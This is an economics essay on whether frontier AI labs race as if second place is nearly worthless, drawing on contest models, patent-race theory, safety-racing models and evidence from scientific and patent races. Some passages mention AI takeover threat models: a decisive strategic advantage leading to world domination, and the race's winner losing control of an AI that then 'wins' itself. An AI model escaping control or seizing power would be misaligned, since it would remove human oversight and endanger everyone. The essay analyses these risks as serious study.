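# Do frontier AI labs compete as if second place is nearly worthless? Evidence from pay, talent flows and strategy

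## The question, the two pictures and the companies

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples in late 2026, and several other American and Chinese companies are at or close to that level. Executives, politicians and journalists often describe the rivalry between these companies as a race. Many of them mean a winner-take-all race, in which the first company to build sufficiently advanced AI gets nearly all the value and the rest get almost none. If the labs see their situation that way, it would help explain why they spend so heavily and why none of them wants to slow down alone. But they might instead be competing in a more ordinary way, for position in a very large and fast-growing market.

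Much of the disagreement is about the runner-up share, s, which is the value of second place as a fraction of first place. If the prize, the total value of finishing first, is V, then second place is worth sV and moving up from second to first is worth (1 − s)V. Suppose V is $1 trillion. If s is 0.05, second place is worth $50 billion and moving up is worth $950 billion. If s is 0.7, moving up is still worth $300 billion. A large enough V can produce fierce competition even when s is high, so fierce competition alone is weak evidence about s.

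In a winner-take-all race, s is near zero. In the rival picture, several companies share a large market, as they do in cloud computing, where companies rent out computers and software over the internet. Amazon had 26% of that market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Measured by sales, second place was worth about 0.73 of first, and third place about 0.62. The figure is similar for cars, with s at roughly 0.8, since Toyota sold 11.3 million vehicles in 2025 and Volkswagen just under 9 million, according to The Business Times's *Toyota retains top auto crown in 2025 with record sales* (2026).

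These figures make second place look somewhat better than it is. They measure sales, and profits can be much more lopsided. They also come from mature industries, so they include only the companies that survived. A company in second place early on may be gone by the time the market settles, so the value of second place today has to account for that risk.

### Two prizes

People who argue about whether second place is worth much are often talking about different prizes. One is today's market for AI services, where companies sell subscriptions and charge businesses for using their models. In June 2026, Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* judged that this was unlikely to be a winner-take-all market. Its reason was that most large investors will in effect buy a slice of every big AI company, but that has little to do with customers. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*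 offers better evidence. None of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long, and the research institute Epoch AI puts the best freely downloadable models only about four months behind the closed ones. The leader can charge only so much when customers can switch to a model that is nearly as good.

But the same facts are bad for everyone's profits. Yeni Şafak also cites Morningstar data showing a 97% fall in the price of AI text processing since the end of 2024. If prices kept falling and use didn't rise to match, s could be close to 1 simply because first place was not worth much either.

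The other prize is the hoped-for reward for being first to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the research that produces better AI, so that each advance may speed up the next. AI does not yet have that capability, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, though Anthropic warned earlier in 2026 that it could arrive sooner than people are ready for. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus for the company's stock market listing as making this the core business plan, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails. Even that reading does not imply that s is near zero, because a company can believe it must reach recursive self-improvement to survive and still think that reaching it second would be fine.

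A company can consistently believe that second place is tolerable in the market but fatal in self-improvement, and the belief about self-improvement can dominate even when the company holds it weakly. As an invented example, suppose the market is worth $1 trillion to the leader and s is 0.7, so first place is worth $300 billion more than second. Suppose the company also sees a 1% chance of a self-improvement prize worth $100 trillion, with s at zero. The expected gain from being first to that prize is $1 trillion, more than three times as much. So a company that is 99% sure it is in an ordinary industry could still have reason to race, provided it trusts its guess about the size of the unlikely prize. The result depends almost entirely on that guess, which nobody knows how to check.

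The two prizes are also hard to separate in practice. Revenue from today's customers pays for compute (the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models), which a lab needs to pursue either prize.

### The case for a runner-up share near zero

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the classic version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The first project to gain this advantage could choose to stop anyone else from gaining it. Bostrom thought this was more likely the faster AI moved from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

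A fixed delay leaves a lab further behind when capability grows faster. If two labs follow the same path six months apart and capability doubles once a year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to a month, the same six-month lead is a factor of 64.

That arithmetic alone does not make s zero. Six months later, the second lab reaches the level the first lab had and can do whatever AI at that level can do. For second place to be worth nothing, the leader has to use its temporary lead to shut the follower out permanently, whether by force, by taking all the customers or by buying up scarce resources. This is the weakest step in the argument when it is applied to companies, which operate under governments, courts and competition law. Bostrom's argument applies to them only if an AI is powerful enough to make those constraints irrelevant,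 or a government is willing to lend its power to the winner.

Racing may be unwise even if the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2025) assume that superintelligence would give a state such an advantage militarily, and conclude that a race between states would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of damage to liberal democracy. They argue that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it could rely on the others to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the others did. The essay *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar objection about companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

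### The case against

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before the release of GPT-5, Scott Alexander asks who won the race for electricity, cars or computers. Edison, Benz, Ford and Gates got rich, but the overall balance of power between countries didn't change, every developed country ended up with the technology, and latecomers such as Toyota became as important as the pioneers. He argues that this happened because most technologies come in degrees. When the United States built stealth bombers, for example, its enemies had slightly worse planes. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't.

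Alexander thought AI was much more like the bomber, because a lab two years behind still has a model, even if it is a worse one. He accepted one exception: if AI crosses a threshold and then improves itself explosively, whoever crosses second has lost. He was sceptical that this would happen while compute was so often the limiting resource. He also thought the winner would probably then lose control of the AI, because there would be no time to find and fix its faults between one level of capability and the next.

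Alexander is mostly writing about countries, and his argument is weaker for companies, because which carmaker leads matters a great deal to the carmakers' shareholders, though little to the world. His point that being early doesn't guarantee being on top decades later still applies to companies. He also makes an exception for the second prize, self-improvement, so a lab could accept everything he says about electricity and still race for it.

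In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) makes a different objection, which would hold even if s were zero. She argues that a situation is not necessarily a race just because people are racing. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the incentives are not those of a chess tournament, so their strategy is a mistake. She also imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can. Nobody is sure whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, so the fact that other cities are pulling is a poor reason to join them.

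Grace questions whether V is positive for a company that gets there by rushing. She had made the point before in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Time, 2023), where she said the eventual winner may be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprinting could break the ice for everybody. She added that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter to most people, though it may matter a lot to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune. None of this shows that V is negative, which Grace calls an open question, but it does show that we cannot infer the payoff from the companies' behaviour.

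### Payoff, belief and conduct

There are three separate questions: what second place is actually worth, what the companies believe it is worth, and how they act. Any combination of answers is possible. A lab might race because it wrongly believes s is near zero. It might believe s is near zero and still hold back, because it fears what it would be the first to build. Or it might think second place is comfortable but spend as if it were not, because investors and staff prefer to be with the leader.

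Evidence on one question is often weak evidence on the next. Companies have reasons to talk up the prize when they are raising money. They also have legal reasons to list every danger in a prospectus, and Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told CBS News that such filings commonly include a wide range of risks. Conduct is harder to fake than statements, but it is evidence of a company's beliefs only if the company would have acted differently had it believed otherwise. This applies to Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded lab, as much as to its rivals.

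### The companies in late 2026

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and earns its revenue from subscriptions and business customers. Business customers brought in more than 40% of revenue in early 2026, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026). A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. After a restructuring in October 2025, the foundation held 26% and Microsoft held 27%, as Jacobs reported in *Microsoft now owns 27% of OpenAI*. Microsoft's stake had fallen to 24% by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank together committed $110 billion in the 2026 round, $35 billion of it conditional.

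Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, worried that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic makes Claude and mostly charges by use. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over a year, though the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Amazon was due to hold 14.7% and Google 13.7% after the listing, both without votes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The seven founders own about 10%, by a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). But they cast 50.1% of the vote through a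 special share, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's listed parent, and Meta is the listed owner of Facebook and Instagram. Both can fund AI from advertising, and Google also has its cloud business. Anthropic gets substantially all of its revenue from AI, so a bad second place would hurt it more. xAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. SpaceX's AI business rents compute to Anthropic, a direct competitor, which will pay about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

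Microsoft sells software and cloud services, and took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of its sales. It has also begun building its own models and announced seven in 2026, as HotHardware reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026). The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, a listed e-commerce and cloud company; DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; and Moonshot, which sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. All three have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

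These ownership stakes affect s directly. If Anthropic finished first and Google second, Google would still own more than a tenth of Anthropic, and Microsoft has a larger stake in OpenAI. The stakes give second place a minimum value for their owners as long as the winner keeps honouring its shareholders' claims, which is not safe to assume if the race is for world domination.

### Pay in shares

Labs pay many of their staff partly in stock. This stock-based compensation can take the form of shares, options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) or promises of shares later. Vesting is the schedule by which an employee comes to own the grant. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years, and leaves after two. The engineer keeps half, worth $2 million at the original price, and loses the rest.

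If the share price has tripled in the meantime, that half is worth $6 million. But under the usual American accounting rules, the company bases its expense on the shares' value at the grant date, so it reports a cost of $2 million. The reported expense can therefore be much higher or lower than what staff finally receive.

Shares in a private company are also hard to turn into cash. Staff can sell some of them in a tender offer, an organised sale that is usually to outside investors or back to the company. A stock market listing lets them sell to anyone, but often after a delay. The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders at Anthropic must wait up to 180 days, and the founders up to 365. It also reports that other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading.

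## What each picture predicts

Suppose two companies compete, and each company's chance of winning is its share of their combined spending. A company that spends $30 billion against a rival's $20 billion has a 60% chance of winning. First place pays V, second place pays sV, and neither company gets back what it spent. Economists call this a lottery contest because each dollar spent is like a lottery ticket.

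Each company gets at least sV whatever happens, so the contest is really over the difference, (1 − s)V. If one company spends x and its rival spends y, the company's expected profit is

sV + (1 − s)V × x/(x + y) − x

Another dollar of spending raises a company's chance of winning by about y/(x + y)². The company keeps spending until that extra chance is worth a dollar, which happens when (1 − s)V × y/(x + y)² = 1. Two identical companies spend the same amount, so y = x and each spends (1 − s)V/4, a quarter of the gap in value between first and second place.

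Both pictures can predict the same heavy spending. If the winner's prize, V, is $1,000 billion and the fraction of it that the loser collects, s, is zero, each company spends $250 billion. If V is $1,667 billion and s is 0.4, the loser collects about $667 billion, but the gap between winning and losing is still $1,000 billion, so each company still spends $250 billion.

Each company's expected profit does differ, from $250 billion in the winner-take-all race to about $917 billion in the other contest. But an outsider can't use those figures without knowing V, which nobody knows. Comparing a leader with a follower avoids this problem.

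### When one company is behind

Suppose the trailing company has to pay three times as much for the same amount of effort, perhaps because its researchers are less productive or its chips cost more. The leader then puts in three times as much effort and wins three times out of four. With V at $1,000 billion, the results are:

| | s = 0 | s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by each company | $187.5bn | $112.5bn |
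| Leader's expected profit | $562.5bn | $737.5bn |
| Follower's expected profit | $62.5bn | $437.5bn |
| Leader's profit divided by follower's | 9 | about 1.7 |

The two companies spend the same amount, but the follower gets a third as much effort for its money, so comparing their budgets would not show which company was ahead. The ratio of their profits is much more useful. It falls from 9 to about 1.7 as s rises from 0 to 0.4, and it does not depend on V, because doubling V doubles both profits.

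The ratio depends on how far behind the follower is. When s is zero, the ratio is the square of the follower's cost disadvantage, so a threefold disadvantage gives 9 and a 1.3-fold disadvantage gives about 1.7. A follower worth 60% of the leader could be far behind in a market that rewards second place, with a 25% chance of winning, or close behind in a winner-take-all race, with a chance of about 43%. An outsider therefore needs a separate estimate of those chances to infer much about s from a company's value. Share prices also reflect investors' beliefs, which may differ from those of the company's managers.

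The loser has so far been able to collect sV without spending anything, which is too generous because a lab that stops training new models will soon stop being second. Suppose the follower must pay a further $100 billion to stay in at all, and gets nothing if it leaves. At s = 0 it expects $62.5 billion before paying that cost, so it leaves. At s = 0.4 it expects $437.5 billion, so it stays. The gap between the prizes determines how hard the companies try, but whether a trailing company takes part depends largely on the size of the second prize.

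### Tournaments for pay

Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, found the same pattern among employees. In their model, an employer fixes two prizes in advance, W₁ for the winner and W₂ for the loser, and two workers compete for them. Before the contest, each worker decides how much to invest in skill. Each worker's output is skill plus luck. The worker with the higher output wins, and the margin doesn't affect the pay.

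The workers invest until the cost of a little more skill equals (W₁ − W₂) × g(0). Here g(0) measures how likely luck is to leave two equally skilled workers almost tied, which is when a little extra skill can decide who wins. So investment depends on the gap between the prizes, while their level affects only whether workers enter the contest and how much they expect to gain from it.

Luck weakens the incentive to invest. If luck follows a normal distribution and its spread doubles, g(0) halves, and the gap between the prizes must double to produce the same investment. An AI lab might therefore spend modestly in a winner-take-all race because it thinks the result will depend on lucky discoveries, so modest spending is no better a guide to s than heavy spending.

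The model offers another explanation for very unequal pay. Lazear and Rosen give the example of a vice-president whose salary triples on promotion to president. The new president hasn't become three times as skilled overnight, but the prospect of the higher salary made all the vice-presidents work harder. *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments* (Rosen, 1985) adds that the top prizes have to be especially large, or people who are already near the top will slacken off.

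A lab could pay a few researchers enormous sums to motivate the rest, whatever second place in the industry is worth. This motive explains large promotions and bonuses better than it explains large offers to people at other labs, because an employer that wants to motivate its own staff would normally promote one of them.

### Giving up in patent races

Economists have studied races between companies since long before modern AI, mostly by modelling patent races. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) presents one of the most influential of these models, and *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) sets it out in detail. The first company to make an invention gets V and the others get nothing, so s is zero by assumption. Each company chooses its research effort at the start and pays for it all at once. That effort determines its chance of making the discovery in any short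 period. A company's chance of coming first is its own effort divided by the total effort of all companies, exactly as in the lottery contest.

When more companies join Loury's race, each makes less effort, though their total effort rises. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, so that companies pay for research as they go until one succeeds. In their version, each company works faster when it has more rivals. Vickers warns that this compares a lump sum with a rate of spending, and that a company's total spending could still fall in Lee and Wilde's race because the invention arrives sooner. Both models set s to zero but predict different responses to new rivals, so a lab speeding up when a competitor appears is poor evidence about s.

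The assumption that losers get nothing was never essential. According to Vickers, Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982) allowed rivals to imitate the invention and receive some payoff. A more serious problem is that in all three models, a company that has searched for ten years without success is no closer to the discovery than one that started yesterday. Vickers argued that these are not properly models of races, because nobody can be ahead.

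In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), two companies start at given distances from a finishing line, so one can be ahead of the other. They take turns spending money to move towards the line. There is no luck. If one company is far enough behind, it gives up, and the leader continues at the pace it would have chosen without a rival. If neither is far enough ahead at the start, the company with the first turn immediately moves far enough ahead to make the other give up, provided the prize is worth pursuing at all.

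Whether a company can make its rival give up depends partly on how far ahead it is. It also depends on how much each company values the prize, how patient each is and how efficiently each turns money into progress. A company that starts behind could still make its rival give up if the rival knew that the company was much keener to win.

Suppose two companies are racing for a $10 billion prize. The leader needs two more rounds of research and the follower needs three. Each round costs $1 billion. The companies take turns, starting with the follower, and can do only one round per turn. If both continue, the leader finishes on its second turn, when the follower still has one round left. The leader would pay $2 billion to win $10 billion, so the follower can't make it quit by staying in the race. The follower therefore gives up immediately, even though it is only one round behind and could finish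 for $3 billion.

Now suppose finishing second is worth $4 billion. The follower spends its $3 billion, comes second and makes a $1 billion profit. The two pictures differ most clearly over a company with no chance of winning, which has a reason to keep going only if second place is worth something.

Trailing companies usually have some chance of winning, though. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds luck to such a race and finds that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that their efforts increase as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds much the same in a two-stage race, where both companies speed up if the follower draws level. In one of the uncertain races in Vickers's thesis, the follower makes some effort until the end, although the leader is by then very likely to win.

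*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* sets a stricter condition for staying in the race. A follower whose chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's will still drop out unless it has some chance of becoming the favourite. AI companies seem to have that chance, since the lead changes so often. A trailing lab that keeps training frontier models might therefore think second place is worth having, or it might think second place is worthless but expect to be first next year. Its decision to stay is evidence about s only if it has little chance of overtaking the leader.

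Some companies may also be racing to protect what they already have. Vickers considers a race in which one company mainly wants to stop its rival from winning, as a monopolist might when a newcomer threatens its market. Vickers finds that this motive gives the company a strategic advantage. Google could be in this position if it fears that chatbots will replace its search engine. It would then have reason to spend heavily on AI even if second place in AI itself were quite profitable.

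Vickers's thesis also gives a reason to doubt that a price war means the market will stay open to several companies. When companies compete for a series of patents, fierce price competition can make one increasingly dominant, because the company with lower costs often has more to gain from the next patent. Under gentler competition, companies are more likely to keep overtaking each other. So the steep fall in AI prices could be followed by a smaller share for the runner-up.

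### Cutting corners on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete through both capability and risk-taking. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the disaster gives every team a payoff of zero.

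A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works. It gets 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The runner-up share s is therefore 1 − e.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader, whose safety level is q, is ahead by Δ. If the second team accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − e)q. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below q − Δ. Its safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected payoff is then about q − Δ. The two options are equally good when q = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the second team to overtake. If Δ is at least e, the leader can be completely safe.

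With a lead of 0.3 and s = 0, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If s rises to 0.4, e falls to 0.6 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.5. If s is 0.7 or more, the leader takes no risk. A larger lead has the same effect as a larger runner-up share, so a cautious lab may just have a large lead.

Enmity in this model covers anything that makes a rival's success unwelcome, so the runner-up share is not purely commercial. A lab's leaders might expect second place to be very profitable and still have an e close to 1, because they think the rival would use its AI badly. The lab would then race as though s were zero, even though its shareholders had no reason to want that.

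Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object to the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. They add a parameter for how decisive a small lead is, and find that more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most conditions. Decisiveness is separate from s, because a small lead could settle who comes first even in a market where second place pays well. If labs cut corners, they may do so because small leads matter a great deal, because second place is worth little, or both.

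Their change also undermines the best-known result in *Racing to the Precipice*, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Emery and colleagues find this holds only when small leads are extremely decisive. Otherwise, public information often makes the race safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less.

Companies could also raise s by agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to companies that promise to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. The promise shrinks the gap between winning and losing. Suppose s starts at zero, the winner gives away half its prize, and the companies regard a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, the effective s rises to 0.375. The companies gain most from joining when the competition is most dangerous, so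 a lab that believed s was near zero could have a strong reason to sign, as long as its rivals signed too.

### The runner-up share in recent AI models

Two papers from 2026 include the follower's share in the payoffs, though their players are states. In Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the leader gets (1 − S)V and the follower gets SV, where V is now the total value they divide. The value of second place as a fraction of first, s, is therefore S/(1 − S), so s = 0.4 corresponds to S ≈ 0.29.

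If deploying the AI costs I and the AI is safe with probability π, each player prefers to go first once V is above I/((1 − 2S)π). The harm from a disaster that would hit both players equally does not affect the comparison. Moving s from 0 to 0.4 makes the threshold about 2.3 times as high, and with equal shares no value of V makes going first better. Tan assumes S is close to zero, arguing that the first mover would come to dominate everything from research to military power. The paper does not measure this assumption about the technology.

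*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a safe winner a payoff of 1 and a safe loser 1 − W, so s is 1 − W. Each state chooses between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the state wins, and pausing to make its AI safe. The main question is how bad a catastrophe has to be, relative to the prize, before a state prefers to pause.

For two evenly matched states with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that if the other state also pauses, pausing makes sense only when a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as the prize is good at s = 0, or 0.8 times at s = 0.3. If the other state keeps racing, these thresholds rise to about 8.9 and 5.9. A modest runner-up share therefore makes a joint pause much easier to sustain, but helps much less if a state would have to pause alone.

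Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of experts, but they have no such source for W, which they set at 1 and 0.7 to illustrate the effect. Both papers therefore show what follows from a given runner-up share without establishing what the share is, although it can be measured in other industries. The values they use would not apply to companies anyway, because a state that comes second could lose its independence.

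### From the models to the evidence

The salary a lab will offer depends on the gap in value between first and second place. Suppose one researcher would raise a lab's chance of winning by a hundredth of a percentage point. If the gap is $1,000 billion, that researcher is worth $100 million to the lab, whether V is $1,000 billion with s at zero or $1,667 billion with s at 0.4. Hiring the researcher from the only rival is worth about twice as much when the labs are evenly matched, because it also weakens the rival. This is true at any value of s, so even a high premium for poaching is weak evidence about s.

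Labs' share grants to staff are more revealing. In the unequal contest above, a 0.01% stake in the leader is worth about $56 million when s is zero, and the follower would have to give a researcher a 0.09% stake to match that. When s is 0.4, the follower needs to give only about 0.017%. Staff who dislike risk would ask for more in either case. If s is near zero, a trailing lab should struggle to keep people with its own shares, and should either lose them to the leader or pay them in cash.

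The cost of selling to a rival depends on the gap in value between first and second place. If renting out compute raises a rival's chance of winning by one percentage point at the seller's expense, the seller loses $10 billion in expected value when V is $1,000 billion and s is zero, and $6 billion when s is 0.4. A seller that charges less than that loss presumably thinks the gap is smaller, or has little chance of winning anyway. It may also reason that the rival would otherwise rent from someone else.

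Companies in a winner-take-all race have a great deal to gain from a limit that binds them all. If two identical companies both halved their spending, their chances of winning would not change, and at s = 0 and V = $1,000 billion, each would save $125 billion. A lab's support for such a limit therefore does not show that it is relaxed about coming second. A lab that slows down alone, with a close rival behind it, provides better evidence, because it lowers its own chance of winning.

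For six kinds of evidence, the predictions and the main rival explanations are:

| Evidence | If s is near 0 | If s is sizeable | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Labs make enormous offers to people who might tip the race. Staff at trailing labs want cash or a much larger stake. | Offers can be just as large if V is large. Shares in a trailing lab still attract people. | Rare skills, contests for promotion inside a lab, or a parent company with plenty of cash |
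| Staff movements | Researchers leave trailing labs for the leader, especially as the gap widens. | Researchers move in both directions, and trailing labs keep many of their best people. | Beliefs about safety, better managers, more compute, or a wish to start a company |
| Company values | A lab that is well behind is worth a small fraction of the leader. | A lab that is well behind keeps a large fraction of the leader's value. | A follower that is closer than it looks, profits from other businesses, or a stake in the leader |
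| Exits | Labs with little hope of overtaking stop training frontier models. | Such labs stay and compete for second place. | Labs may leave because they run out of money, or stay because they still hope to overtake. |
| Sales to rivals | Labs refuse to supply close rivals, or charge enough to cover their own lower chance of winning. | Labs supply rivals at ordinary commercial prices. | Spare capacity, a need for cash, other suppliers the rival could use, or a seller that no longer expects to win |
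| Restraint | Labs slow down alone only when they are well ahead, but may support a limit that binds everyone. | Slowing down alone costs less, so labs do it more readily. | Fear of disaster, new laws, lawsuits, or a shortage of compute |

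## Races elsewhere and races in the laboratory

The models above take the runner-up share, s, as given. Measuring it requires competitors who reached nearly the same result at nearly the same time, so that any difference in their rewards comes from the order in which they finished. Such races are hard to find because losers often give up and leave no record. Economists have found many of them in an archive of protein structures and in the files of the US patent office.

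### Scientists who came second

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Each protein has one right answer, so a second paper on the same protein mostly confirms the first. Journals require authors to upload the structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps it private until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later.

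Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used this hidden period to identify races. They looked for teams that had uploaded a structure before a rival's structure of the same or a very similar protein became public. The team whose structure came out first won. The loser had finished without seeing the winner's work, and would probably have been first if the winner hadn't existed. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

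In one of them, a team at the University of California, Irvine uploaded the structure of an enzyme complex in March 2013, and a team at Leiden University uploaded a nearly identical one a week later. The Irvine team published its paper in *Science* in June, and it collected 52 citations in five years. The Leiden team's paper appeared in a less prominent journal in August and collected 39. Measured by citations, s was 0.75 in that race.

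Across all the races, losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning ones over five years, so s was about 0.79. They were also about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. But their chance of being published at all was about 85%, compared with 88% for winning papers.

Differences in scientific ability probably explain little of the losers' penalty. Teams from top-50 universities won slightly more often, but the two sides' structures were about equally accurate, and adjusting for the teams' past records barely changed the results. Most of the penalty came from journal editors. In races where both papers reached a ranked journal, the loser received 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer after Hill and Stein accounted for which journal each paper was in. AI companies don't have to get past an editor, although a large customer that picks a single supplier might have a similar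 effect.

Results also varied widely around the average. When the two structures came out within a month of each other, the papers received about the same number of citations. When the gap was eight months, the loser received about half as many as the winner, though part of that difference may be because weaker papers took longer to publish. Reputation also affected the split. A well-known team that beat a lesser-known one got 65% of their combined citations, while a lesser-known team that beat a well-known one got only 46%, fewer than the loser, which puts s at about 1.2.

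There are two reasons to think losing was worse than the figure of 0.79 suggests. First, scientists on losing teams received 20% fewer citations for their other work over the next five years, and 34% fewer if they were early in their careers. Second, the main sample includes only teams that had already finished. Hill and Stein separately studied teams that had collected their data but not yet uploaded a structure when a rival's came out. Those that carried on received 28% fewer citations than the winner, and that figure excludes teams that gave up.

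The teams that carried on took about 1.4 years longer than teams that had already uploaded their work. They often added more proteins to their papers, or studied what a protein does as well as its shape. They were also more likely to use an existing structure as a template for solving their own, which suggests that the winner's work helped them.

### What the scientists expected

Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project but a rival had published the same result first, in *Science*, and to predict what would happen next. The table compares their average answers with the data. The last column covers only the races most like the one in the survey, in which at least one paper appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the losing team learned it had been beaten soon after uploading.

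| | Scientists' estimate | All races | Races most like the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Loser's citations as a fraction of the winner's (s) | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The scientists thought second place was worth about half its real value, and they greatly overestimated their chance of finishing second. Because these errors multiply, their estimates implied that the risk of losing reduced an average project's expected citations by about 16%, whereas the reduction in the most comparable races was about 1%.

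Only 822 of the 8,984 people contacted replied, and those who worried most about losing may have been more willing to answer. Some respondents may also have been thinking of rival papers that overlapped with theirs in ways the archive doesn't record. That could explain much of the gap in the first row, but it explains the third less convincingly.

In a companion paper, Hill and Stein found that the most promising proteins attracted more teams, who finished faster and did lower-quality work. Someone who saw only this rushing might reasonably have concluded that second place was nearly worthless. The biologists misjudged the penalty for losing even though they had years of experience and could look up citation counts. AI executives know their own sales better than a biologist knows the average penalty, but they have seen far fewer finished races. Their beliefs about s could be as wrong as the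 biologists' were, in either direction.

### Companies that lost a patent

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone. Bell got the patent and founded a hugely successful company, and few people now remember Gray. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, looked for modern races of this kind.

The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months. If two companies apply to patent the same invention within that time, the second is unlikely to know about the first. The examiner later rejects any of the second company's claims that already appear in the first application. Thompson and Kuhn searched for these rejections in about 4.2 million documents written by examiners. They found that 10–11% of patents were in races, with the highest share in computing (16%) and the lowest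 in biotechnology (5%).

In the patent races Thompson and Kuhn studied, 67% of losers still received patents, because two inventions are rarely identical. The losers' patents were narrower, though, and took about 0.7 years longer to be granted. In one race, Cardiac Pacemakers applied in April 2005 for a patent on a way of detecting events in the heart, and Pacesetter filed an overlapping application eight months later. The examiner refused some of Pacesetter's claims, but both companies received patents.

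Thompson and Kuhn estimated the effect of winning by comparing patent applications filed within six months of each other, because their order should be close to random. The 100 companies with the most patents won and lost these races about as often as they would by chance. Winners were 11% more likely to do further research on the invention, and did 14% more of it, judging by later patents that cited their own. Losers tended to move to related ideas. Thompson told MIT Sloan (2020) that losers who don't abandon the invention have to "invent around" the winner's patent.

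None of these figures is a value for s, because the study didn't measure what the patents earned. It also leaves out any race in which one company dropped out before filing. Harris and Vickers predicted that followers would drop out when second place pays nothing, so second place may have paid unusually well in the races the study sampled.

Thompson and Kuhn found no effect on a company's total research spending or profits. Large companies enter so many races that their wins and losses roughly cancel out, which would not help an AI lab that had bet everything on one race. Hong (2024), in *Beyond the finish line*, proposes that losing a patent race makes companies innovate more than winning does, because of managers' own concerns. If that is right, a burst of research from a lab that has just fallen behind may reflect those concerns more than the value of second place.

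### Drug companies and their rivals

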